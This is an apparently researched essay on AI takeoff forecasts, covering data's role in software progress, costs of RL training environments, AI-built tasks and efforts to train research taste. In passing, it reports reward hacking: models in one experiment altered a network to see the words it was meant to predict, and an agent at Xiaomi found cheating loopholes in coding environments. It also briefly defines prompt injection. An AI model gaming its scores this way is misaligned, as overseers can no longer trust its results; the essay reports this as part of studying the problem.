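Gundlach and colleagues give data a small role, but they didn't test it. They took their estimate, a factor of at most 3, from other research. A factor of 3 would account for 11% of the doublings in the 22,000-fold trend. Their own total falls short of that trend by a factor of 6.5. If data explained the whole gap, its share would be 19%, though a co-author stresses that they don't claim it does. The gap is very uncertain, because changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction moves their total from 3,360 to anywhere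 between 485 and 35,860.

| Work | Measure of progress | Gain from data | Data's share of software doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark questions, 2019 to 2025 | 12× | 52% to 92% |
| Byrnes | Cost of matching GPT-2 on benchmarks, 2019 to 2026 | 8×, a guess | 45% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | 3× to 6.5×, not tested | 11% to 19% |

Byrnes's figure comes from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from data. He says he has no experience of training language models, so his breakdown is more a plausibility check than a measurement.

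The estimates conflict less than they appear to. Practice questions can improve a model's answers a lot without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text, so data looks more important when progress is measured by benchmarks. Patel and Han's estimate also starts in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, so it leaves out the gains from that switch. Overall, data seems to have supplied roughly half or more of recent gains on benchmarks, and perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the longer-term decline in prediction error.

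Algorithms have clearly kept improving without help from data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small model to a set standard on a fixed dataset as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress in the speedrun, with model size also held fixed, is about 1.6 times a year. That is a doubling every 18 months, less than half the pace of the eight-month trend.

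### What scale does to the returns parameter

Gains that depend on scale could matter more for an explosion than data does. Davidson reasons that if progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, then growing compute produced half of the doublings credited to researchers, so the returns parameter r halves.

Davidson and Houlden's median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. By their formula, each doubling of software would then take about 15% longer than the last instead of 3% less time, so progress would slow. The top of their range would fall from 3.6 to 1.8, and progress would still accelerate.

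A halving is plausible. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress in the fixed-compute case came from the switch to Transformers. Among leading models, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes to scaling more than the whole rise in benchmark scores between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. But that analysis compares released models, and it doesn't separate data from a company's other advantages.

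Ho also describes a correction that would raise r. Some estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, but he thinks tenfold is closer. A tenfold improvement is about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one, so an r of 1.2 based on the lower figure would become 2.5. Halving that to account for scale would bring it back to about 1.3. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before examining this evidence, but he doesn't rule it out. Davidson had concluded by November that the real effect of scale was probably small.

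Tillman adds that scale-dependence makes the past a weaker guide in both directions. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, an intelligence explosion that begins after another big build-out of chips might produce many improvements that today's researchers can't find.

### Whether it matters to call this a compute limit

Davidson classifies the problem as a shortage of compute, because it results from compute growing slowly and would arise however much data a company had. With an r of 0.6, software progress slows however the problem is classified.

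Ho suggests that better training environments might get around a compute limit, since gains from data may depend less on scale. In that case, a large role for data in past software progress would make an explosion more likely if AI can produce the data, and less likely if it can't.

The label also matters if compute keeps growing during takeoff, as in the AI Futures Model. More chips would then restore the scale-dependent gains, but only if there were enough data to train on. The 2022 correction, for example, was to train on more text for a given amount of compute. A forecaster who lowers r once for compute and again for data should therefore check that they aren't removing the same gains twice.

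### Reinforcement learning and paid experts

None of these experiments measures the kind of data that matters most for takeoff forecasts. Patel and Han mainly compared different selections from the same web archive. They didn't test expert demonstrations, synthetic data or training environments, and they acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on difficult science and maths questions were equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. That figure combines the effects of the new training method and the new tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a way to predict how reinforcement learning scales, because the field had no established method. Their framework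 helps compare algorithms but doesn't settle how much a newer set of environments contributes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Past progress may not divide cleanly between data and training methods. Millidge calls the success of reinforcement learning partly a data breakthrough, because models first had to learn enough from text to solve some tasks by chance. The commenter who raised AlphaGo Zero replies that the tasks would have been useless without the training method. If data and training methods are worth little without each other, the share of progress credited to data could be large or small depending on which one a researcher removes first.

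Spending roughly indicates how much companies value this material. In 2025, Millidge estimated that two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell. He thought this spending was plausibly growing as fast as spending on compute, three- or fourfold a year, but said he lacked the data to show it.

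## Whether AI can take over building training environments

AI companies' spending on training data is now well above the level Millidge estimated in 2025, although the public figures are rough. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, reports that investors and industry insiders put that year's spending at more than $10 billion, nearly all of it from about five companies. In mid-2026, Xu Chao reported in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that SemiAnalysis analysts expected data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't show how fast spending is growing.

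Companies spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If five companies each spent that much, $10 billion in data spending would be about a tenth of their total spending on research computing. That is close to the weight of 0.1 for human data in the earlier examples. However, this comparison leaves out salaries, and the $10 billion covers all kinds of training data.

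Estimates for environments alone are scarcer. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would have paid for about nine days of computing. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes figure in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but that figure also includes ordinary labelling work.

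### Who builds environments, and how

In January 2026 SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 startups selling training environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Some copy websites, and others build software engineering tasks. Larger firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly ratings and labels, have entered the same market. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms mainly offer people, because they can staff a big project faster than an AI company could hire. In July 2026 Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune. Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* describes the purchase as a way to combine Mercor's network of five million experts with software for building realistic simulations.

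AI companies also build environments themselves, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said the companies were doing more of this. Building in-house saves them the supplier's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, they already have the expertise.

To build a training environment for office work, software engineers usually start by making a working copy of a program, such as a spreadsheet or a customer database, and filling it with realistic records. People from the relevant profession then design tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score attempts. The builders test whether a model can cheat and whether the tasks are the right difficulty. If the model never succeeds at a task, another person may have to solve it without seeing the answer, to confirm that it is possible. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds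 of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

Less has to be invented for coding environments because programmers have already written the problem, the fix and the tests. SemiAnalysis describes an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and keeps those that describe a real problem and include tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the pipeline then runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests. Private code is also valuable for this, and SemiAnalysis believes that buyers are acquiring some failed startups just to turn their repositories into environments.

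### What they cost

Prices depend on how realistic the environment is and whether the buyer wants it exclusively. The best figures for China come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report about the country's new data companies from the business news site Huxiu.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 in rare cases | Barber and Denain |
| Best software engineering tasks, mid-2026 | More than $10,000 | Xu |
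| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with an environment builder | From about $300,000 to over $1 million, often per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) | Huxiu |
| Record of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) | Huxiu |

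Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. The simulated software is often a small part of the total cost. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, a hundred copies would cost $2 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Tasks cost more in total because a company needs so many of them and stops using each one once its model has mastered it.

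Huxiu reports that Chinese AI companies have started to calculate the return on each data purchase, for example by comparing models trained with and without a supplier's data, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be bad. Some suppliers reportedly automate the work without the customer's agreement, paying experts to put their names to data that AI produced.

### Whether experts are scarce

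Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. One of his company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI to follow. The company needs experts in such attacks to design the tasks, but McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He says many other fields have the same problem, and that a company trying to go too fast will "just produce slop".

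A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed. In this founder's experience, finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee asked how a company can be sure its contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks.

They may be describing different fields. There are millions of accountants, but very few people can reliably break the defences of a leading AI model. AI could plausibly take over checking and coordination fairly soon, which would help with building accounting tasks but would do little for a field in which hardly anyone knows what a good task looks like. Top AI researchers are scarce as well, but an AI company already employs some of them and has to decide whether their time is better spent on designing tasks or on research.

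The founders of Mechanize, another environment builder, agree with McIntyre. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that specialists' unwritten knowledge has become the bottleneck to AI progress. An AI can't learn to be an infrastructure engineer from tasks that reward any setup that runs, because the job is to build systems that survive failures, attacks and growth over many months. They think the people who design environments to teach such skills need to work on them full time. Mechanize and Trajectory Labs both make money from the shortage they describe, though they are also well placed to observe it.

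### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

Mechanize's founders also have a numerical argument for paying a lot per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from what it costs to train on a task. In August 2025 they expected a single attempt at a typical task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. They valued the computing at $15 per million tokens, the price at which xAI was then selling the output of its Grok 4 model, because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that output. If the model makes 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

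500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

A company usually trains on the same task several times, in experiments as well as in the final run. Five uses bring the total to $2,400. At about 100,000 tokens, the typical length when the estimate was written, the total for five uses would be $480.

They then argue that data and compute are complements, so saving on one wastes money spent on the other. If a task will use $2,400 of compute, a company that buys a poor task for $100 saves little and may learn almost nothing from the run. They predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models and move away from both cheap contractors and automatically generated tasks. Mechanize sells carefully built environments, so this is the conclusion that best suits its business.

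Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated average spending by a factor of ten or more. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, he estimated that a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of computing in total, with 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's five rounds of 64 attempts make 320, which is within that range, so nearly all the disagreement is about the cost of one attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50.

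Greenblatt gave two reasons for his lower figure. Companies train on plenty of smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and their prices can easily be three times their computing costs. Dividing $7.50 by three gives $2.50, and using 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000 lowers that to $0.50, in the middle of his range. He accepted that the gap was much smaller for the hardest tasks. He also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning, because they can buy more chips from an established industry but have no comparable way to buy good environments quickly.

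Prices since then partly support both. The best software tasks now cost more than Mechanize predicted, but the typical range of $200 to $2,000 at the start of 2026 was below its prediction. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has published enough detail to repeat Mechanize's calculation. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on one of the company's model families, gives 16 attempts per task and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, each pass would cost $26 to $36 per task, compared with Mechanize's $480.

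Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on computing for reinforcement learning of the larger of its two models. Each training step used 1,568 tasks. At $2,000 apiece, the tasks for one step would have cost $3.1 million, more than the computing for the entire run. A company with Xiaomi's budget has to get most of its tasks for less than $2,000 each, whether or not Mechanize is right about the market leaders.

Even the leading AI companies would struggle to buy enough hand-made tasks if reinforcement learning keeps growing. DeepSeek's R1 model practised on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each without a break. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that if a company used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of training, its model would need around 10,000 years' worth of such tasks.

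If each task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years would be about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion, which the largest companies could probably afford. But if building each one took an engineer a week, as Reed says it does at Mechanize, the work would occupy about 220,000 engineers for a year. Barnett and colleagues propose solving this by having models rebuild existing software from a specification. Each copy can be checked against the original program, because the two must behave identically. So much software already exists that the supply of tasks would be large, though they admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering.

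### Better environments and the existing trend

Greenblatt expects better environments to sustain the existing pace of AI progress rather than raise it, because they already drove a substantial part of past progress. He wrote that each major advance looks big enough from inside a company to push progress above the trend, but the trend consists of such advances, and progress would have slowed without them. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at large scale, and later training them on huge amounts of text.

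One objection is that companies had only just begun to take training environments seriously, so most of the gain was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the people and money for building them would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful. Companies shift their priorities all the time, and past progress already includes the benefit of those shifts.

He also considered that AI might eventually be able to build good environments for itself. He accepted that this could accelerate progress, as automating other parts of AI research could, but expected it to happen gradually. Before AI can build excellent environments alone, it can help people build mediocre ones, so there is no obvious point at which the supply would jump. He guessed that a new class of high-quality environments takes engineers a few days to build, and that an AI would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80%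 of the time to do the work mostly alone. If the trend at the time continued, AI would reach that level in about three years.

AI's coding ability has since improved faster than Greenblatt expected, at least on software tasks that are easy to check. AI-built environments may also have contributed to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, though METR's overall estimate doesn't separate out their contribution. Greenblatt's argument about the past still looks sound. His forecast of a gradual handover is harder to assess because frontier companies publish little about how they make their training data. Much of the detailed evidence comes from academic groups and Chinese companies.

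### What AI already builds

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, provides the cleanest comparison with human-made tasks. In the experiment, one model both creates bugs and repairs them. To create a bug, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the problem. The same model then receives the broken code with the original tests and must make them pass.

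Automatic checks reject a bug unless it makes working tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. A valid bug earns the model that made it

reward = 1 − 1.8 × s

where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that the model fixes 10% of the time earns 0.82, while one it fixes half the time earns 0.1. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is −0.8. The model thus has a reason to make bugs that are difficult but possible to fix, though this turned out to matter little. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well.

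Wei and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same repositories, using descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-taught model outperformed this copy throughout training. It gained 10.4 percentage points on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, even though both benchmarks use descriptions in ordinary language and the self-taught model had practised without them.

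AI therefore did better than people at writing tasks, but it needed code that people had written and some advice. When the researchers just asked the model to add bugs, it made trivial one-line changes and learned little from them. It learned most when they also told it to undo past changes recorded in a repository's history, which meant reusing decisions that programmers had made. Wei and colleagues think this connection to real code is necessary, because someone who practised only with a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but could not gain the knowledge that real programs contain.

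In another comparison, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that an 8-billion-weight model trained only on AI-written programming problems scored about as well as one trained on real problems. Scores changed little whether the AI wrote the problems starting from real contest questions or from random snippets of code. However, most of the gains were on easy problems, and performance on medium ones fell.

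Reports on complete models describe automation on a larger scale. The 1,827 environments that DeepSeek's agent built for V3.2 came with 4,417 tasks. For each environment, the agent collected data from the internet, wrote the tools a model would use, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check it. It then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. These were still difficult. In a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best models from other companies solved at most 62%.

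AI had a part in making nearly all of the roughly 85,000 tasks that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists, but it built the whole environment for only about 5% of them. AI wrote the questions for another 50,000, in which the model searched the real web. The rest were mostly software bugs from GitHub, for which people had supplied the program, the problem, the fix and the tests, and an AI agent had installed the software. Buying all 85,000 tasks at the going rate would have cost between $17 million and $170 million.

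By October 2026 Xiaomi was using AI for more of the work. Its agents built working imitations of office software, filled them with documents and records that agree with one another, and wrote tasks and scoring rules. Other agents reviewed the results and rewrote rules that were too strict or too lenient. This produced thousands of environments. An earlier version of the model did the scoring during training, and grading accounted for about 13% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model.

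People were still involved at the start of most of these pipelines. Xiaomi collected real files from professional work and its employees' requests to coding assistants. It also used public code changes, licensed data from commercial suppliers, and software vulnerabilities from a public database of tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. This gain is the combined effect of all the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI-made ones contributed more or less than the rest.

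In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project to train models to operate a computer, a coding agent built six detailed replicas of applications, including email, a calendar and a tool for managing machine learning experiments. The developers first recorded people using such applications, and the agent revised each replica until it behaved like the application in the recordings, usually after three to five rounds. People also wrote a few example tasks of each type for a language model to imitate.

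| Work | What people supplied | What AI made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Repositories that were ready to run; advice on which bugs to make | Bugs and tests | Better than human-made tasks on the same repositories |
| *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* | Contest questions or snippets of code to start from | Programming problems | About equal to real problems; gains mostly on easy ones |
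| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Types of task and material on the web | 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks | Hard for leading models, which solved at most 62% of a sample |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Work files, employees' requests, code changes and licensed data | Thousands of office environments and many coding tasks | Coding score up from 58.4 to 72.6 with all tasks combined |
| *Fara-1.5* | Recordings of people using applications; example tasks | Six applications with tasks | Replicas behaved as in the recordings after a few rounds |

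### How much of the output is usable

AI can produce environments much faster than it can produce good ones. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who complained that everyone uses AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks AI generated for simulated websites were feasible. A model learns nothing useful from failing an infeasible task, because it did nothing wrong. After AI checked and repaired the websites up to three times, 90.7% of tasks were feasible, and further rounds brought little improvement.

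Tasks that reward cheating also reduce the supply of usable tasks. Xiaomi had an AI agent look for ways to cheat in its coding environments, and the agent found many that the developers had not seen. The developers kept closing loopholes and the agent kept finding more, until it could no longer cheat in any environment.

Human-made tasks also have faults. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks human programmers had reviewed, after a check of 138 of them found serious problems in 59.4%. AI-made environments therefore only have to be good enough after repair to replace what companies buy now, and AI seems able to do most of the repairs itself for websites and ordinary coding tasks.

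### More of the same, or new skills

Most of these successes produce more tasks of a known kind or make them faster to run. Wei and colleagues' model invented new bugs, but researchers already had thousands of bugs to train models on and a standard way to score repairs. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) is a particularly clear example because its tasks resemble AI research. Its pipeline turns existing machine learning benchmark problems into miniature versions, most with 120 to 150 data samples. Running a model's code then takes 14 seconds on average instead of 196, so a company can run nearly 14 times as many attempts in the same time. But a model can't learn from the miniatures which methods will still work in a large training run.

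Of the three kinds of shortage described at the beginning, AI has gone a long way towards solving quantity for coding and routine computer work, but it has done less to solve coverage. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, was meant to learn tasks from the semiconductor industry, for which training data is scarce. AI built the environments and multi-step tasks from real work scenarios that experts had reviewed. The same process later carried over to game development, but the knowledge of what semiconductor engineers do had come from the original expert-reviewed scenarios.

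*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) draws a similar distinction for text. In preparing data for the first stage of training, DeepSeek removed AI-written material that added little information, reasoning that it mostly rephrased what the data already contained. DeepSeek also involved more human experts than before in defining good data. A thousand AI-made variants of one accounting task could have the same weakness, because they give a model more practice but no information about the parts of accounting that no one has described.

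AI 2027 assumes that training environments can be built quickly. The 2026 evidence supports this for the engineering, much of which AI already does without being a superhuman coder. The evidence is weaker that AI can choose what models should practise and how to judge the results. Those choices are hardest to make for research taste.

In fields that have experts, using AI to expand a few human examples into many tasks could still change the forecast considerably. Suppose a company needs 10,000 tasks in a new field and 50 experts can each write one a day. Writing all of them by hand takes 200 working days. If AI can expand 100 expert scenarios into 10,000 good tasks, the experts need two days to write the scenarios, plus some time to check a sample of the tasks. The company would still have to find the 50 experts, agree with them on what good work looks like, and train a model to see whether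 the tasks help. Those steps could take weeks even if AI built every environment overnight.

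## Whether research taste can be trained without human judgment

Agreeing on what good work looks like is the hardest of these steps for research taste. Judging a research direction can take weeks of experiments, and the results can still be misleading, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Forecasts depend on research taste because when coding is fast, a company soon has more ideas than it can test. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding first. Once it does, a company with a fixed supply of chips can speed up mainly by running better experiments.

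Suppose the company can test only one idea from each pair, and one idea in each pair works. If it picks at random, half of its experiments succeed. If it picks the right idea 77% of the time, it gets 1.54 times as many successes from the same chips. Even if it always picked correctly, it would only double its successes. To gain more, it would need more candidates to choose from, or better ones. The best researchers in the AI Futures Model get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, so they must be good at more than choosing between two proposals.

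*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, separates two skills. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on and noticing when an odd result deserves attention. Tactical taste is designing experiments to distinguish between rival explanations and interpreting the results. To train either skill, a company needs a way to decide what to reward.

| Reward signal | Where human judgment enters | How a model could score well without good taste |
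|---|---|---|
| Results of experiments the model proposes | People choose the problem, the starting code and the measure | Repeat safe ideas, or exploit flaws in the measure |
| Forecasts of known results | People decided which ideas to test and publish | Learn which kinds of method usually win in papers |
| Later citations or adoption | Other researchers decide what to cite or use | Predict which topics will be fashionable |
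| An AI judge with a rubric | People set the goal, and the rubric comes from their papers | Write detailed plans that satisfy every item |
| Expert ratings | Experts supply every label | Learn which techniques the raters like |

### Predicting results that already exist

Published papers record thousands of comparisons between research methods, and a model can train on them without anyone running a new experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected such comparisons from conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each item describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and the task is to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

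Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs of research ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before training. The 52% may slightly understate what the untrained model knew, because a prediction counted as correct only if the model gave the same answer with the two ideas in either order.

Wen and colleagues also asked 25 experts about 45 difficult pairs on language models, with five experts voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the trained model on 29. The most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, gave a combined score of 27, two fewer than the model.

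Nobody rated ideas to train this model, but human judgment was already in the data, since researchers had chosen which ideas to test and had mostly published the ones that worked. A model might exploit this by always favouring the newer method, but Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They then tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut would have picked the winning idea and 69% where it would have picked the losing one, so shortcuts may explain some of the performance but not most of it.

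The evidence is weaker for unpublished ideas. The model was right in 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Later work reduced the compute needed for such forecasts and began to use them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public leaderboards to train small models, which matched or beat frontier models at predicting which ideas would win. It didn't measure whether the predictions help anyone choose what to work on. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this with an AI agent that could propose many more solutions than it could run. When a language model with no extra training predicted which candidate was most promising, the agent's average score on machine learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to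 0.711. When the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, the score reached 0.729. The gains are modest, and two fifths of the total came from the pilots, so reading the plans and code did not fully replace running experiments.

In these tests someone else supplies the candidates, but *rTaste* (2026) has an agent read a new paper and propose five inexpensive experiments of its own. Before any of them runs, the agent ranks the five and forecasts whether each will reach a preset threshold. Rewarding only accurate forecasts would fail here, because a model could be right every time by proposing experiments with obvious outcomes. Teams of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. If that holds more widely, adding copies of an AI won't make up for its lack of research taste.

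### Rewarding experiments that work

A model can also learn from the results of its own proposals. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns hundreds of written ideas into code, runs them in parallel and returns a score for each. They used it on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, and on improving the GRPO algorithm for training a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems.

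Their first method did not change the idea-generating model's weights. It ran a batch of ideas, gave the model the scores, and prompted it for variations on the successes as well as completely new ideas. Ten rounds produced large improvements over the starting code.

| | Accuracy on maths problems | Time to train the small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| AI search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
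| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in maths came from the best student on a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The speedrun record is a much harder standard because it built on many competitors' improvements. The AI nearly halved the training time, while people had cut it by a factor of 17.

The winning maths idea was to simplify GRPO and then tune it carefully. Finding it was useful, but Si and colleagues didn't test whether their ideas still help with larger models or other data. A company would want to know that before committing to a large training run.

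Their second method comes closer to training taste. They used the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning to train the model to have better ideas. The average idea improved. In the maths task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, counting failed runs as zero. But the best idea in each round got no better.

In the speedrun task, the model learned to keep proposing two easy changes. One replaced the method for keeping the network's internal values in a stable range, and the other averaged saved copies of the weights. These two made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. An ambitious idea is more likely to produce code that fails, and failure scored zero, so safe ideas tended to score higher. A research company has more reason to want ambitious ideas, because it can discard 127 poor ones if the 128th is a breakthrough.

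This may be due to the reward rather than the approach. A company could reward the best idea in a batch instead of the average one. The trained model was also small. Si and colleagues tried several remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the early rounds.

The computing expense will be harder to avoid. Each speedrun experiment used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so 68 rounds of 128 ideas would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, even though the language model had only 124 million weights. A company can't run thousands of practice experiments at the scale of its largest models, where good judgment saves the most.

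People also had to make sure the score was valid. Several times during early development, models altered the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers rewrote the evaluation to prevent this. Once the score was reliable, nobody needed to rate individual ideas.

### Experts who haven't seen the results

Asking experts for their opinion takes much less work than carrying out every idea. In a 2024 study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, experts judged AI-written ideas more novel than ideas from other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how well such judgments predict the results when the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from that study. AI had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours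 on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure used in both rounds of review. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant when each project counted once. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are poor evidence about what current models would propose. The findings about the reviewers are less dated. Their first scores were only weakly related to the later ones in most cases, partly because they had assumed that the experiments would work and had overlooked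 missing baselines and high costs. A model trained on those first scores would have learned to propose ideas that impress reviewers before the experiments are run.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After pairs of researchers discussed their ratings, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the rater was strongly confident. It rose to 83% when the two proposals were also at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

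The recorded discussions show why filtering was necessary. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, while 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. More careful raters would fix the misreadings, but the other two causes would remain.

After filtering, the benchmark contains 92 comparisons. Baig and colleagues put human accuracy on these at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance. The models did poorly partly because they overrated proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When given examples of earlier ratings, they often looked for the techniques a particular researcher preferred.

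A large AI company could easily afford these labels. Four researchers each spent about half an hour per question on 45 questions, so 92 usable comparisons took 90 hours. At that rate, 6,000 comparisons, the number that Wen and colleagues trained on, would take about three person-years. But the labels would be opinions about experiments nobody had run, and the company would have to keep buying new ones as the field changed.

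Taste in safety research may be unusually hard to train without human judgment, because many of the field's questions concern future AI systems and have no agreed measure of success, whereas a new method for training language models can at least be scored.

### Citations and rubrics from published papers

Citations are a human judgment that companies can collect for free. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to form 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts, which raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, so the training mainly brought a small model up to the level of a much stronger general one.

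Abstracts usually report results, so judging them is easier than judging an idea in advance. *TastyBench* removed the results from 38 papers on reinforcement learning and asked models to predict which ones gathered citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. The missing results may be only part of the reason, because these papers were also more alike than the ones Tong and colleagues paired.

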